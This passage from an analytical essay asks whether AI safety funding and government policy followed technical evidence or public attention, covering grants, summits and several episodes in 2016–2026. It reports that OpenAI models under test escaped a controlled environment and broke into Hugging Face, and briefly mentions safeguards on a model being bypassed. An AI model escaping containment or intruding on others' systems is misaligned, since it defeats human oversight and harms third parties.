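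With totals this small, the date of one grant can change the result. If a funder had approved a $5 million grant in December 2022 instead of January 2023, governance grants would have grown 4.3 times in 2022 and fallen by 12 percent in 2023, even though the earlier date would have made little difference to the recipient. Awards of that size are not rare. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave $6.9 million to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

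Grants that last several years cause a larger distortion, because databases usually record the whole sum on the date of the award. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to launch CSET, a Washington think tank. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) lists the grant under risks from advanced AI. In August 2021 the same funder added $38.9 million over three years, again under AI risk. That award is almost eleven times the $3.6 million in the governance series for 2021, so the series must leave it out. The reason may be that CSET was classed as a national security institute, which is defensible, but its main funder counted it as AI risk work.

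The next table shows the growth rates with CSET included. The last row assumes that CSET received equal amounts each month over the length of each grant. It leaves out a smaller award from January 2021.

| Way of counting | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Growth in 2022 | Growth in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance series alone | 3.6 | 10.3 | 18.4 | 2.9 times | 1.8 times |
| CSET's 2021 grant added in full on its award date | 42.5 | 10.3 | 18.4 | 0.2 times | 1.8 times |
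| Both CSET grants spread over their terms | 20.0 | 34.3 | 42.4 | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |

The last row is probably closest to what governance organisations could spend, though other grants in the series may also have covered several years. Its figures rise steadily, with no break after the release of ChatGPT. They also show that policy work was receiving tens of millions of dollars a year before the public took an interest. CSET had raised more than $100 million by 2021, in three rounds.

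Technical grants can also be spent over several years after they are awarded. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy gave $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. All of it counts towards that year's peak, but the center could keep spending it until 2026. The later fall in awards therefore overstates any fall in research.

### Falling assets, FTX and cryptocurrency

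Several events unrelated to AI progress also affected the totals. Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Moskovitz still held much of his wealth in shares of Meta, Facebook's parent company. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger 2024) reports that the assets had recovered half of that loss by March 2024, which brought them to about three quarters of their value at the end of 2021.

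A second large funder, the FTX Future Fund, opened and shut down in 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set it up in February. McAleese estimated from the fund's grants database that it had given about $32 million to AI safety by August. A narrower count of named grants comes to $18.7 million. The money paid for research tools, prizes and theoretical work, and $250,000 went to AI Impacts for its survey of machine-learning researchers.

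FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, nineteen days before ChatGPT's release. Many recipients of grants made after 11 August had to return the money, and others had made plans around money that the FTX Future Fund had promised but could no longer pay. Any comparison of funding in 2022 and 2023 therefore has to account for the loss of a major donor as well as the release of ChatGPT.

In 2022, Open Philanthropy's technical and governance grants, FTX's estimated giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $18.1 million came to roughly $122 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, mostly for work on AI risk. In 2023, FTX gave nothing, and Tallinn's fund gave $33 million according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), or $42 million on another count. The total was then between $95 million and $104 million, so by this estimate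 private funding fell by 15 to 23 percent in the year after ChatGPT's release. The totals leave out Open Philanthropy's grants for evaluations and combine sources with different definitions, so funding could have risen slightly, but not by a large amount.

Of the private donors, Tallinn's fund is the most likely to have responded to ChatGPT, since its giving roughly doubled. But it was also one of the few places grantees could turn when they lost their FTX funding, and the timing doesn't show how much of the increase was due to each.

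*Historical EA funding data* (2025) described a steady decline in grants across effective altruism since 2022, though its author later added data that changed some of the conclusions. A reader calculated from the figures that grants for long-term and existential risks were 13 percent lower in 2024 than in 2022.

Two cryptocurrency gifts to MIRI had already distorted the funding figures for 2021. An anonymous donor gave $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network, gave $4 million. Together the gifts equal three and a half times MIRI's projected spending for 2024, which helps explain how it could turn to public advocacy without raising more money first.

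The Future of Life Institute received a far larger cryptocurrency gift in 2021, worth $665 million. McAleese left it out of his chart of annual funding, which is reasonable in a record of yearly spending because an institute can hold such a gift for many years. The gift was about twice as much as all the AI safety grants he counted from Open Philanthropy between 2017 and 2024, and including it would make 2021 the peak of private funding until at least 2025. It also gave the organisation behind the pause letter ample money well before ChatGPT. Public campaigning may owe more of its funding to the rise in cryptocurrency prices than to any AI system.

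### More staff before more grants

Open Philanthropy changed its plans after ChatGPT. Late in 2022 it began to reconsider how to divide its money between global health and catastrophic risks, a category that includes AI and pandemics. It had paused new commitments on catastrophic risks and lifted the pause early in 2023. It then decided to aim to roughly double its spending on them over the next few years. The pause may have moved some grants from 2022 into 2023, which would make growth after ChatGPT look faster than it was.

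Berger gave several reasons for the planned increase. FTX's collapse was one of the clearest. Before it, Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars, and its disappearance cut expected future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half. By default the foundation assumes that the value of work in a field grows with the logarithm of the money spent on it:

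V = k ln F

Here F is total funding and k is a constant. An extra dollar adds k/F of value, so halving F doubles the value of the next dollar. On this reasoning, Open Philanthropy would have had reason to spend more on AI risk in 2023 even if ChatGPT had never existed.

Public interest in AI was also a factor in the decision, mainly because it made policy work look more tractable. Berger wrote that the foundation was surprised by the degree of interest but not by the underlying technology. AI's continued progress had led him to expect more dramatic effects from it, while some colleagues had already thought such advances likely. The foundation still kept the higher standard for these grants that it had adopted after FTX's collapse.

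The immediate result was a hiring round. In 2023, Berger wrote, the expansion was "more about staffing than funding", and grants for catastrophic risks had not yet increased much. Those grants had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, or by about 1.9 times a year, while the number of programme staff only doubled. So the foundation had expanded its grants quickly before ChatGPT and lacked the staff to do so again afterwards. In November 2022 Cotra, whose forecasts had moved so much that summer, began making technical grants. For a time she was the only person there who worked mainly on funding technical research.

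Although its grant totals stayed flat, the foundation did respond by hiring, which counts as a strategy shift. But it responded slowly. In 2025 Berger judged that it had spent too little on technical safety in 2024. He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior people and disappointment with the results of earlier grants, and thought the foundation had been slow to see that better AI models made safety research more productive. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes the same shortage of staff from inside the organisation, where having one fewer grantmaker usually delays millions of dollars in grants by a year.

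### Governments and companies after ChatGPT

The ChatGPT explanation fits public funding best. Britain's £100 million for its foundation model taskforce (about $125 million at the exchange rate used here) was more than Open Philanthropy and Tallinn's fund together gave to AI safety in 2023. The US National Science Foundation committed $20 million to research on safe machine learning over 2023 and 2024, although Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of it.

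Other governments followed over the next two years:

- Britain's research agency ARIA set aside £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI.
- Canada promised its safety institute C$50 million over five years.
- Australia promised A$29.9 million over four years.
- The American institute and a US defence research programme account for about $10 million each.
- The European AI Office accounts for a little over €9 million.

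These programmes and a later British fund for alignment research total about $339 million, but that sum overstates government spending. Most of the figures are budgets that officials announced in advance, and some cover several years. Canada's promise, for example, comes to only C$10 million a year. The British fund also includes money from companies and private donors, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

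Governments had paid for AI research before they set up safety institutes. In 2022 Britain's main research funder announced £117 million for doctoral training in AI, with "responsible and trustworthy AI" as one of several priorities. But no institute for testing advanced models appears in the records before 2023, so it is hard to explain the safety institutes as continuing an earlier trend.

AI companies announced grants soon after politicians became interested. On 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members included Google and OpenAI, announced a $10 million safety fund. In December OpenAI offered $10 million for outside research. These sums were small compared with what companies spent on their own safety staff, which most funding totals omit. McAleese estimated that four companies together spent about $32 million a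 year on their safety teams, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He multiplied the estimated size of the teams by the typical salary, then doubled the result to cover offices, computing and other costs. He thought the estimate was probably too low because companies use far more computing power than nonprofits do.

### The rise of 2025 and 2026

Philanthropic funding began growing rapidly two years after the burst of public attention. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than all the government programmes above combined.

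A forecast from before ChatGPT gives some idea of how unusual this was. In July 2022, *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* fitted a straight line to the foundation's past AI grants and predicted $105 million for 2025. The line was a poor fit, explaining only 40 percent of the variation between years. The foundation's 2023 grants were below the line, but its 2025 commitments were more than three times the prediction.

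Coefficient Giving attributes the expansion mainly to technical and commercial developments. The head of its AI grantmaking came to expect transformative AI sooner because of rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, the revenue of leading companies, and her own daily use of AI. She also wanted organisations to be ready for a possible wave of new donations. She did not list public concern among her reasons. This is the organisation's own account. The staff it hired after ChatGPT also made faster spending possible, but the increase planned in 2023 was only a doubling over several years, and commitments are now on course to rise about sixfold in two years.

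Like the 2021 total, the 2026 total will exaggerate the change in yearly spending because it includes the full value of multi-year grants, such as more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. The largest award, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Manifund noted in November that this grant was still missing from the public database, so anyone relying on the database would underestimate the rise.

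Other donors are also giving more. Manifund, which runs a platform for funding AI safety projects, lists funders that gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and several figures are guesses. Coefficient Giving's share of the total falls from roughly 72 to 54 percent. In 2025, Coefficient Giving also directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more than twice the previous year's amount, though that figure covers all its causes.

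Few of these donors came to the subject because of ChatGPT. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* said that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had long been in the field, and that AI's prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors. One partial exception is the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors and planned to reach about $100 million in 2026.

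The OpenAI Foundation could make ChatGPT's effect on funding much larger. Manifund expects the foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, to give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026, after nothing in 2025. The stake is worth so much partly because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT. Anthropic's founders may also give away part of their wealth. *AI safety philanthropic capital* models both sources and calculates that if the founders owned one more percentage point of Anthropic, safety funding would rise by about $326 million a year. That is one and a half times what the whole field received in 2025, by the paper's strict definition of safety funding. These projections depend on share prices and on promises that donors may not keep, as happened with FTX.

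## Cases where technical evidence and public attention separated

The largest private funder of AI safety more than doubled its commitments in 2025, while many governments said less about AI's risks than they had in 2023. AI capabilities and public attention rose together in the spring of 2023. Their effects are easier to tell apart in five other episodes between 2016 and 2026, when changes in the two differed in size, timing or subject.

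### AlphaGo in South Korea and China

AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016 was a national event in South Korea. Broadcasters carried it live, and DeepMind later put the worldwide audience at more than 200 million, many of them in China.

On 17 March, two days after the last game of the AlphaGo match, the South Korean government announced that it would spend 1 trillion won, then about $860 million, on AI research over five years. The plan included a research institute to be set up with Samsung, Hyundai and other large companies. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky to have learned the importance of AI from the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. But a five-year programme takes more than two days to design, and *Nature* reported at the time that it was unclear how much of the money was new. The match probably affected the date of the announcement, and how the president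 presented it, more than the amount.

AlphaGo's link to China's AI plan is looser. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0 in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, and the authorities stopped most live coverage. Eight weeks later the State Council published a plan to make China the world leader in AI by 2030, with a core industry worth 1 trillion yuan. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", and two professors who had advised the government told the *New York Times* that Lee Sedol's earlier loss to AlphaGo had made a deep impression on politicians.

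The Wuzhen match came too late to have prompted a plan of that size, but the Seoul match could have. But Chinese planners had already included AI in an industrial programme in July 2015, eight months before the Seoul match. From October 2016, they could also read the Obama administration's reports on AI. AlphaGo probably raised the priority of an existing policy.

The match drew a huge audience and provided strong evidence, but neither government treated it as a warning about safety. Both responded with industrial policy. Although the Chinese plan has passages on ethics, law and security, its main targets are industrial. Officials in both countries had watched a foreign company beat their region's best players at a game with great prestige there, and they naturally asked how to catch up. Hardly anyone was there to suggest a different question, because the few dozen people in the AI safety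 field worked mostly in Britain and the United States. They responded to the match by revising their research plans, as MIRI did.

### Rising capability and less official concern in 2024 and 2025

By 2025 there was a simple measure of how fast AI systems were improving. METR, the organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, most of them in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. It fitted a curve to each model's results:

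P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time a person needs for it, and β sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. h is the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time. METR found that h had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It was about five minutes for GPT-4 and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. By the end of that year the best models had reached several hours.

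The tasks are tidier than most real work, and a model that succeeds half the time is often not good enough to use. METR found that the task length at which models succeeded 80 percent of the time was about a fifth of the length at which they succeeded half the time. But the two lengths were growing at similar rates, so the choice of threshold matters little for the trend.

Governments moved in the opposite direction. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, points out that the 2025 statement on AI by the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, does not contain the word "safety". Two years earlier, the G7 had written a code of conduct for AI developers that covered biological threats and models that copy themselves.

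The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 followed the meetings at Bletchley Park and Seoul, but it focused mainly on economic opportunity. The United States and Britain refused to sign its closing statement, and Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety". Soon afterwards Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm from AI, and Congress considered blocking most state AI laws without replacing them with a federal law.

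METR published its results in March 2025, five weeks after the Paris summit, so the delegates could not have considered them. They did have an international scientific report on AI safety, which the governments that met at Bletchley had commissioned, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. It came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit. Specialists had therefore given officials technical evidence directly, in a form written for them, but it had little visible effect on the agenda.

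Donald Trump's return to office is the obvious explanation, and Kraus gives it considerable weight. The Biden administration had led much of the earlier cooperation, and the G7's code drew heavily on promises companies had made to the Biden White House. Some Republicans also suspected that "AI safety" was another name for left-wing rules about speech and race.

But the retreat started before Trump's election. France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models in 2022. In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. Between those dates, investors put €105 million into Mistral, a French AI company. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former digital minister, warned that the cost of compliance could kill the company.

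Mistral's rise was partly a result of ChatGPT. Kraus writes that the chatbot frightened some people and made others afraid of missing out. Google declared a "code red", Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, and American searches for "AI race" increased. The attention that created an opportunity for safety policy in 2023 therefore also created the companies, investments and national ambitions that helped end that opportunity. By mid-2025 OpenAI reported more than $10 billion in annual recurring revenue, which gave governments a concrete benefit to weigh against hypothetical harms.

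Americans' concern about AI stayed close to its 2023 level, so the decline does not fit Downs's issue-attention cycle, in which the public loses interest. Steady concern gives politicians no new reason to act, especially if few voters rank the issue as a high priority.

Kraus's evidence is mostly about words, titles and summit agendas, which can change while the work continues. The British institute kept testing models under its new name, American states kept passing AI laws, and Britain and China held their first dialogue on AI. The opportunity for new international commitments and broad legislation passed, but most of the institutions that governments had created in 2023 survived. This fits Peters and Hogwood's findings on American government.

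The AI safety field did not follow the governments either. Philanthropists increased their grants, MIRI continued its public campaign, and Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers about human extinction in September 2025.

### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8 percent on a demanding American school mathematics contest, compared with 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1. Anyone could download and run R1.

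A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Investors had read that DeepSeek trained its model for less than $6 million, and they feared that AI would need far fewer chips than they had thought. That figure covered only the final training run of an earlier model, V3, and left out salaries, research and failed experiments. DeepSeek had published it in late December, so specialists already knew it a month before the crash. The new developments in January were R1's strong performance and the rise of DeepSeek's free app to the top of Apple's American download chart.

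As with ChatGPT, a popular product led people to notice evidence that was already public. They drew conclusions about money and China. Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry, and one of his prominent donors called it "AI's Sputnik moment", the phrase Kai-Fu Lee had used of AlphaGo. Italy blocked the app because of how it handled personal data, and Australia and Taiwan barred it from government devices. Regulators made these decisions about privacy and espionage quickly, using powers they already had.

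R1 also raised safety questions, which got far less coverage than the share price. Researchers at Cisco tried 50 harmful requests on it and reported that it refused none. Because DeepSeek had published the model's weights (its learned parameters), no government or company could withdraw it if someone later found a dangerous use.

People concerned with AI risk disagreed about what R1 implied for policy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that its low cost was roughly in line with the existing trend and that the United States should tighten its controls on chip exports. Others thought that a stronger Chinese competitor made an agreement between the two countries more urgent. It was easier to win support for the export proposal because it matched what people were already discussing.

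Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day DeepSeek released R1, a week before the market reacted, so R1 did not cause the American turn away from AI regulation. R1 probably did strengthen the theme of competition at the Paris summit, two weeks after the market reaction.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not release to the public. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), Anthropic said the model could find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that some of these flaws had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Anthropic gave the model to a small group of companies, including Apple, Amazon and JPMorgan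 Chase, so they could secure important systems before others built similar models.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about the model. Bloomberg dates the meeting to Tuesday, 7 April, the day of the announcement, although people often describe it as a reaction to the news. The public learned of the meeting only later that week. Anthropic said it had talked to American officials about the model's abilities before the release.

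Press coverage therefore cannot have had much to do with the first meeting. Officials might have read about the model in late March, when reports of a leak mentioned it, but those reports contained few details. More likely, the company privately told officials what its model could do, and they warned the institutions most exposed to it. It also helped that many of the bank heads happened to be in Washington already for a conference.

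This sequence is strong evidence against the view that officials respond only to public attention. It also suggests why officials acted on the evidence in April 2026 when they had not in Paris. Anthropic's claims concerned a specific danger to software that banks use every day. Financial regulators already treated cyberattacks as a threat to financial stability, and in recent years had made banks hold some capital against them. They could hold a meeting without a theory of superintelligence, a new law or anyone's permission.

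The officials were not inclined to do Anthropic a favour either. The company was in court with the Trump administration because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the financial system and unrelated to that dispute. However, the officials seem to have relied largely on Anthropic's own account, and a company can benefit if people think its model is dangerously powerful.

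Public attention mattered more in the following days. On Friday 10 April, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, discussed the model on Fox News, and the Bank of Canada met Canada's major banks about it. The Bank of England was planning a similar meeting. By then the American meeting was in the news, so the foreign central banks could have been responding to the model, to the coverage or to their American counterparts.

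The effects went well beyond banking. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) says the administration's hands-off approach changed markedly with Mythos. In early June, Trump signed an executive order to strengthen government networks against AI-assisted attacks and to set up a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities. The order invited companies to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly ruled out mandatory licences.

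Officials soon acted more forcefully than the order suggested. Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Fable, the public version of Mythos, and the government put both models under export controls. Anthropic had to switch them off for everyone, including its own staff. The government lifted the controls about two weeks later, after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards. The government also asked OpenAI to hold back the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol. Here again, a technical finding from a company led to a government decision, although by June politicians had been reading about Mythos for two months.

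The companies also changed their public position. Axios reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Anthropic justified the call by saying that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code and warning that AI might soon build its own successors without much human oversight. Mythos's hacking ability was not the stated reason.

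### The July 2026 incident and the "kill switch" bill

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported that its systems had been broken into. On 21 July OpenAI said that AI models it was testing had escaped a controlled environment and carried out the break-in.

This event fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event much better than ChatGPT's launch did. It was sudden and harmful, it had an identifiable victim, and most officials learned of it when the public did. Kahn and Forlini note that some security experts had long expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the American nuclear accident of 1979.

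On 25 July, Leong (2026) wrote in *What should the EA community be doing now* that the incident had blown the Overton window open again, and warned that the opening after ChatGPT had not lasted. One reader replied that this was the first AI development his mother had heard of. Another had found many Reddit users dismissing anyone who believed the story as a shill for AI companies. These are only anecdotes, but they illustrate that people can still disagree about whether a widely known event is real.

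Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require the largest AI developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that it would apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from AI models, and to models that took at least $100 million in computing power to develop. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a serious incident, such as one that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

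The bill's sponsors named the incident as a reason for introducing it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) also mentions the export controls on Mythos and Fable, and a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut down AI systems.

The incident probably did not prompt the bill, however. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's report and eight before OpenAI's. The drafters could have heard something privately, since Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the intrusion. But according to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face contained the break-in days before OpenAI connected the activity with its own tests, so the drafters are unlikely to have known what had happened.

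The bill's definitions also suggest that its drafters had other dangers in mind. A "covered incident" must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately looking for a system's flaws in a controlled environment. OpenAI's models escaped during a test. A bill written in response to the incident would very likely have specified whether such an escape was covered, but under this one a lawyer could only argue that the test ended once the models left the controlled environment.

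Other proposals also predated the news. The month before, Moran had introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents, and two other House members had published a broader plan less than two months earlier. Senator Mark Warner had already proposed that the National Security Agency test the most powerful models before release, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). On the same day as the Kill Switch Act, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits for leading developers.

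Kingdon's account explains this sequence well. Lawmakers already had proposals, many of them prompted by Mythos and the government's response to it. The incident made that week a good time to present them, but it did not bring enough support to pass one quickly. On 6 August Lieu was still urging Congress to act before the end of the year, in CNBC's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The White House said only that its technology adviser was monitoring the situation.

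### What prompted the "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Chris Olah.

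Many readers connected the letter with the incident. Fortune wrote that the break-in appeared to have alarmed many people inside and outside the laboratories, which now wanted the government to step in. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* said the signatories' worry about losing control had become concrete days earlier, though it also traced the letter to Anthropic's June call for a verifiable way to pause.

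The letter's stated reason is that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control. It does not mention the incident. The request fits the stated reason. People responding mainly to a break-in would more naturally have asked for better containment, outside audits or incident reports, as members of Congress did.

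The signatories' comments are consistent with the text. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the names and remarks from the first day, contains 70 comments. Only one, by a data engineer at Meta, names the Hugging Face incident, which he or she called a clear warning sign. Many others wrote about the speed of AI progress. A Google engineer who had evaluated AI capabilities for three years said the recent pace had been a shock. An Anthropic researcher said he had written his own code a year earlier and now gave Claude high-level instructions. The head of the Anthropic team that trains Claude's base models wrote that the models did more of the work every month.

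These comments are imperfect evidence of motive. Only about 6 percent of the signatories left one, and the 330 who worked at OpenAI had good reason not to mention their employer's accident. One of them wrote elsewhere that "recent events" had shown that alignment needed more resources than people had thought. The blogger thezvi quotes that remark in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and says the break-in changed his view of whether OpenAI should halt some of its work.

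In its endorsement, also quoted there, Anthropic pointed to its June research on AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI said in its own that progress might one day be so fast that the world would need to pace it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. It would have been hard to coordinate several rival companies and collect over a thousand signatures in seven days, though nobody has published a record of when the effort began.

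Most likely, the trend in capabilities produced the letter and the incident widened its support and audience. The incident's effect is clearest in Altman, who told interviewers that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that OpenAI had paused its own model training because of it. He had as much technical information about AI as anyone, yet an accident at his own company affected him in a way that earlier test results had not.

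Some signatories also wanted to change what their colleagues thought other people believed. John Schulman, by then at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. A Google engineer made the same point about people in China and the United States. The Center for AI Safety had given the same reason for its 2023 statement. Soares thought the new letter was still too soft and complained that phrases such as "emerging risks" let readers imagine far smaller dangers than many signatories had in mind.

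The letter changed an existing debate within the AI safety field. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls that in 2023 some people wanted to save a pause until AI could help with safety research. Its author argued that this time had come, and that coordination should begin at once because it would take a long time. The letter appeared the day after he wrote this, and he called his argument obsolete.

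### The White House accord of September 2026

Pressure on AI companies continued after the summer. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, legislators from California, New York and Illinois called the behaviour of OpenAI's agents a "warning shot" and asked the companies to agree on a joint framework for pacing their work. The appeal came after new reports about the Hugging Face break-in and as OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capability. On 12 September, NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that Amodei and Altman had urged a slowdown and that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing.

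On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards, but the commitments were voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and used the occasion to support the rapid construction of data centres. Basu, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

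The accord contains neither the shutdown powers in Lieu's bill nor the international tools that the laboratories' employees requested. It closely resembles the voluntary promises that seven companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023. Two administrations with opposite views on regulation thus took a similar first step, which suggests that they chose it more because it was easy than because of what either president believed.

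Nobody can attribute the accord to a single cause. By September, officials knew of Mythos, the Hugging Face incident, a more capable OpenAI model and the public appeals of two chief executives. In July, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, had told Kahn and Forlini that the Hugging Face incident might not lead to regulation by itself, but that American regulators had experienced several "wake-up moments" in a short time.

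### Who responded to which signal

The table sets the five cases side by side.

| Case | Technical evidence | Public attention | Official response | AI safety field's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016–17 | Victory at Go about a decade early | Mass audience in East Asia | Industrial plans in Seoul and Beijing | New research plans |
| 2024–25 | Length of tasks AI can do doubles about every seven months | Public concern steady; politicians focus on growth | Less prominence for risk; renamed institutes | More grants; continued advocacy |
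| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | Roughly equal to OpenAI's o1; free to download | Very large, about cost and China | Limits on the app over data; talk of competition | Disagreement over chip controls and cooperation |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Finds and exploits flaws in major software | Limited at first, large within days | Meeting with banks the same day; executive order and export controls in June | Model withheld; Anthropic calls for a way to pause |
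| Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | Models under test escape and break into another company | Large | Two House bills in two days; voluntary accord in September | Debate over a slowdown; employees' letter |

Audience size was a poor predictor of what officials did about safety. AlphaGo and R1 had enormous audiences and led mainly to measures on industry, data and competition. Mythos prompted a high-level meeting before most people had heard of it. In each case, officials acted on the part of the news that matched their existing duties. Science ministries saw a research gap, data regulators saw personal information going to China, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve saw a danger to banks. Advocates who want action on extinction risk have a harder task, because in most countries no office is responsible for it.

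Evidence seems to lead officials to act without publicity when it reaches them through a trusted or at least direct channel, describes a near and specific harm, and calls for action they can take under existing powers. The Paris delegates also got their evidence directly, but it concerned many uncertain risks, and acting on it would have required agreement among dozens of governments. The AI safety field, by contrast, mostly responded to capability in all five cases, and used public attention as an opportunity to make proposals it already had.

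This section includes these five cases because evidence and attention separated memorably in each, so they cannot show how often that happens. Cases in which officials received strong evidence privately and did nothing are especially likely to be missing. If, hypothetically, companies had privately briefed a government about twenty alarming results and it had acted on one, that one would be the only case anyone could write about.

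The cases are not independent either. Officials who had dealt with Mythos in April were readier to react in July, and AlphaGo had already made "Sputnik moment" a familiar phrase by the time R1 appeared. Other things changed along with the evidence, including the American president, the companies' wealth and relations with China. The response to Mythos might have been much weaker if its main strength had been biology, because no regulator in that field could have called the heads of a few large institutions to a meeting the same day.

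Decisions that officials make before a story becomes public are the most useful evidence, because publicity about the story cannot have caused them. For example, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in. It made this request before the public knew about the break-in.

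## When public attention is a good reason to change strategy

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act had drafted it before the Hugging Face break-in and then used the publicity to present it. An organisation with limited money and staff must consider whether anyone will listen to it as well as whether it is right. Public attention can change whether people listen even when the evidence stays the same, so using publicity this way doesn't necessarily mean caring more about headlines than evidence, though it can seem to.

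### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy looks for causes that are important (they affect many people a great deal), neglected (other donors give them little relative to their size) and tractable (there are clear ways to make progress). In March 2024, Berger used these criteria to work out what AI's new prominence meant for the foundation.

Mainstream news now regularly discussed catastrophic risks from AI, so the subject no longer lacked attention. But it was still neglected financially, because few other philanthropists were funding work on it. This mattered more to the foundation's decision, since a foundation mainly supplies money.

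Tractability had clearly improved. Berger pointed to new legislation, high-level international meetings and the safety institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan. These were signs of activity more than of success, and some of the gains shrank when governments lost interest in 2025.

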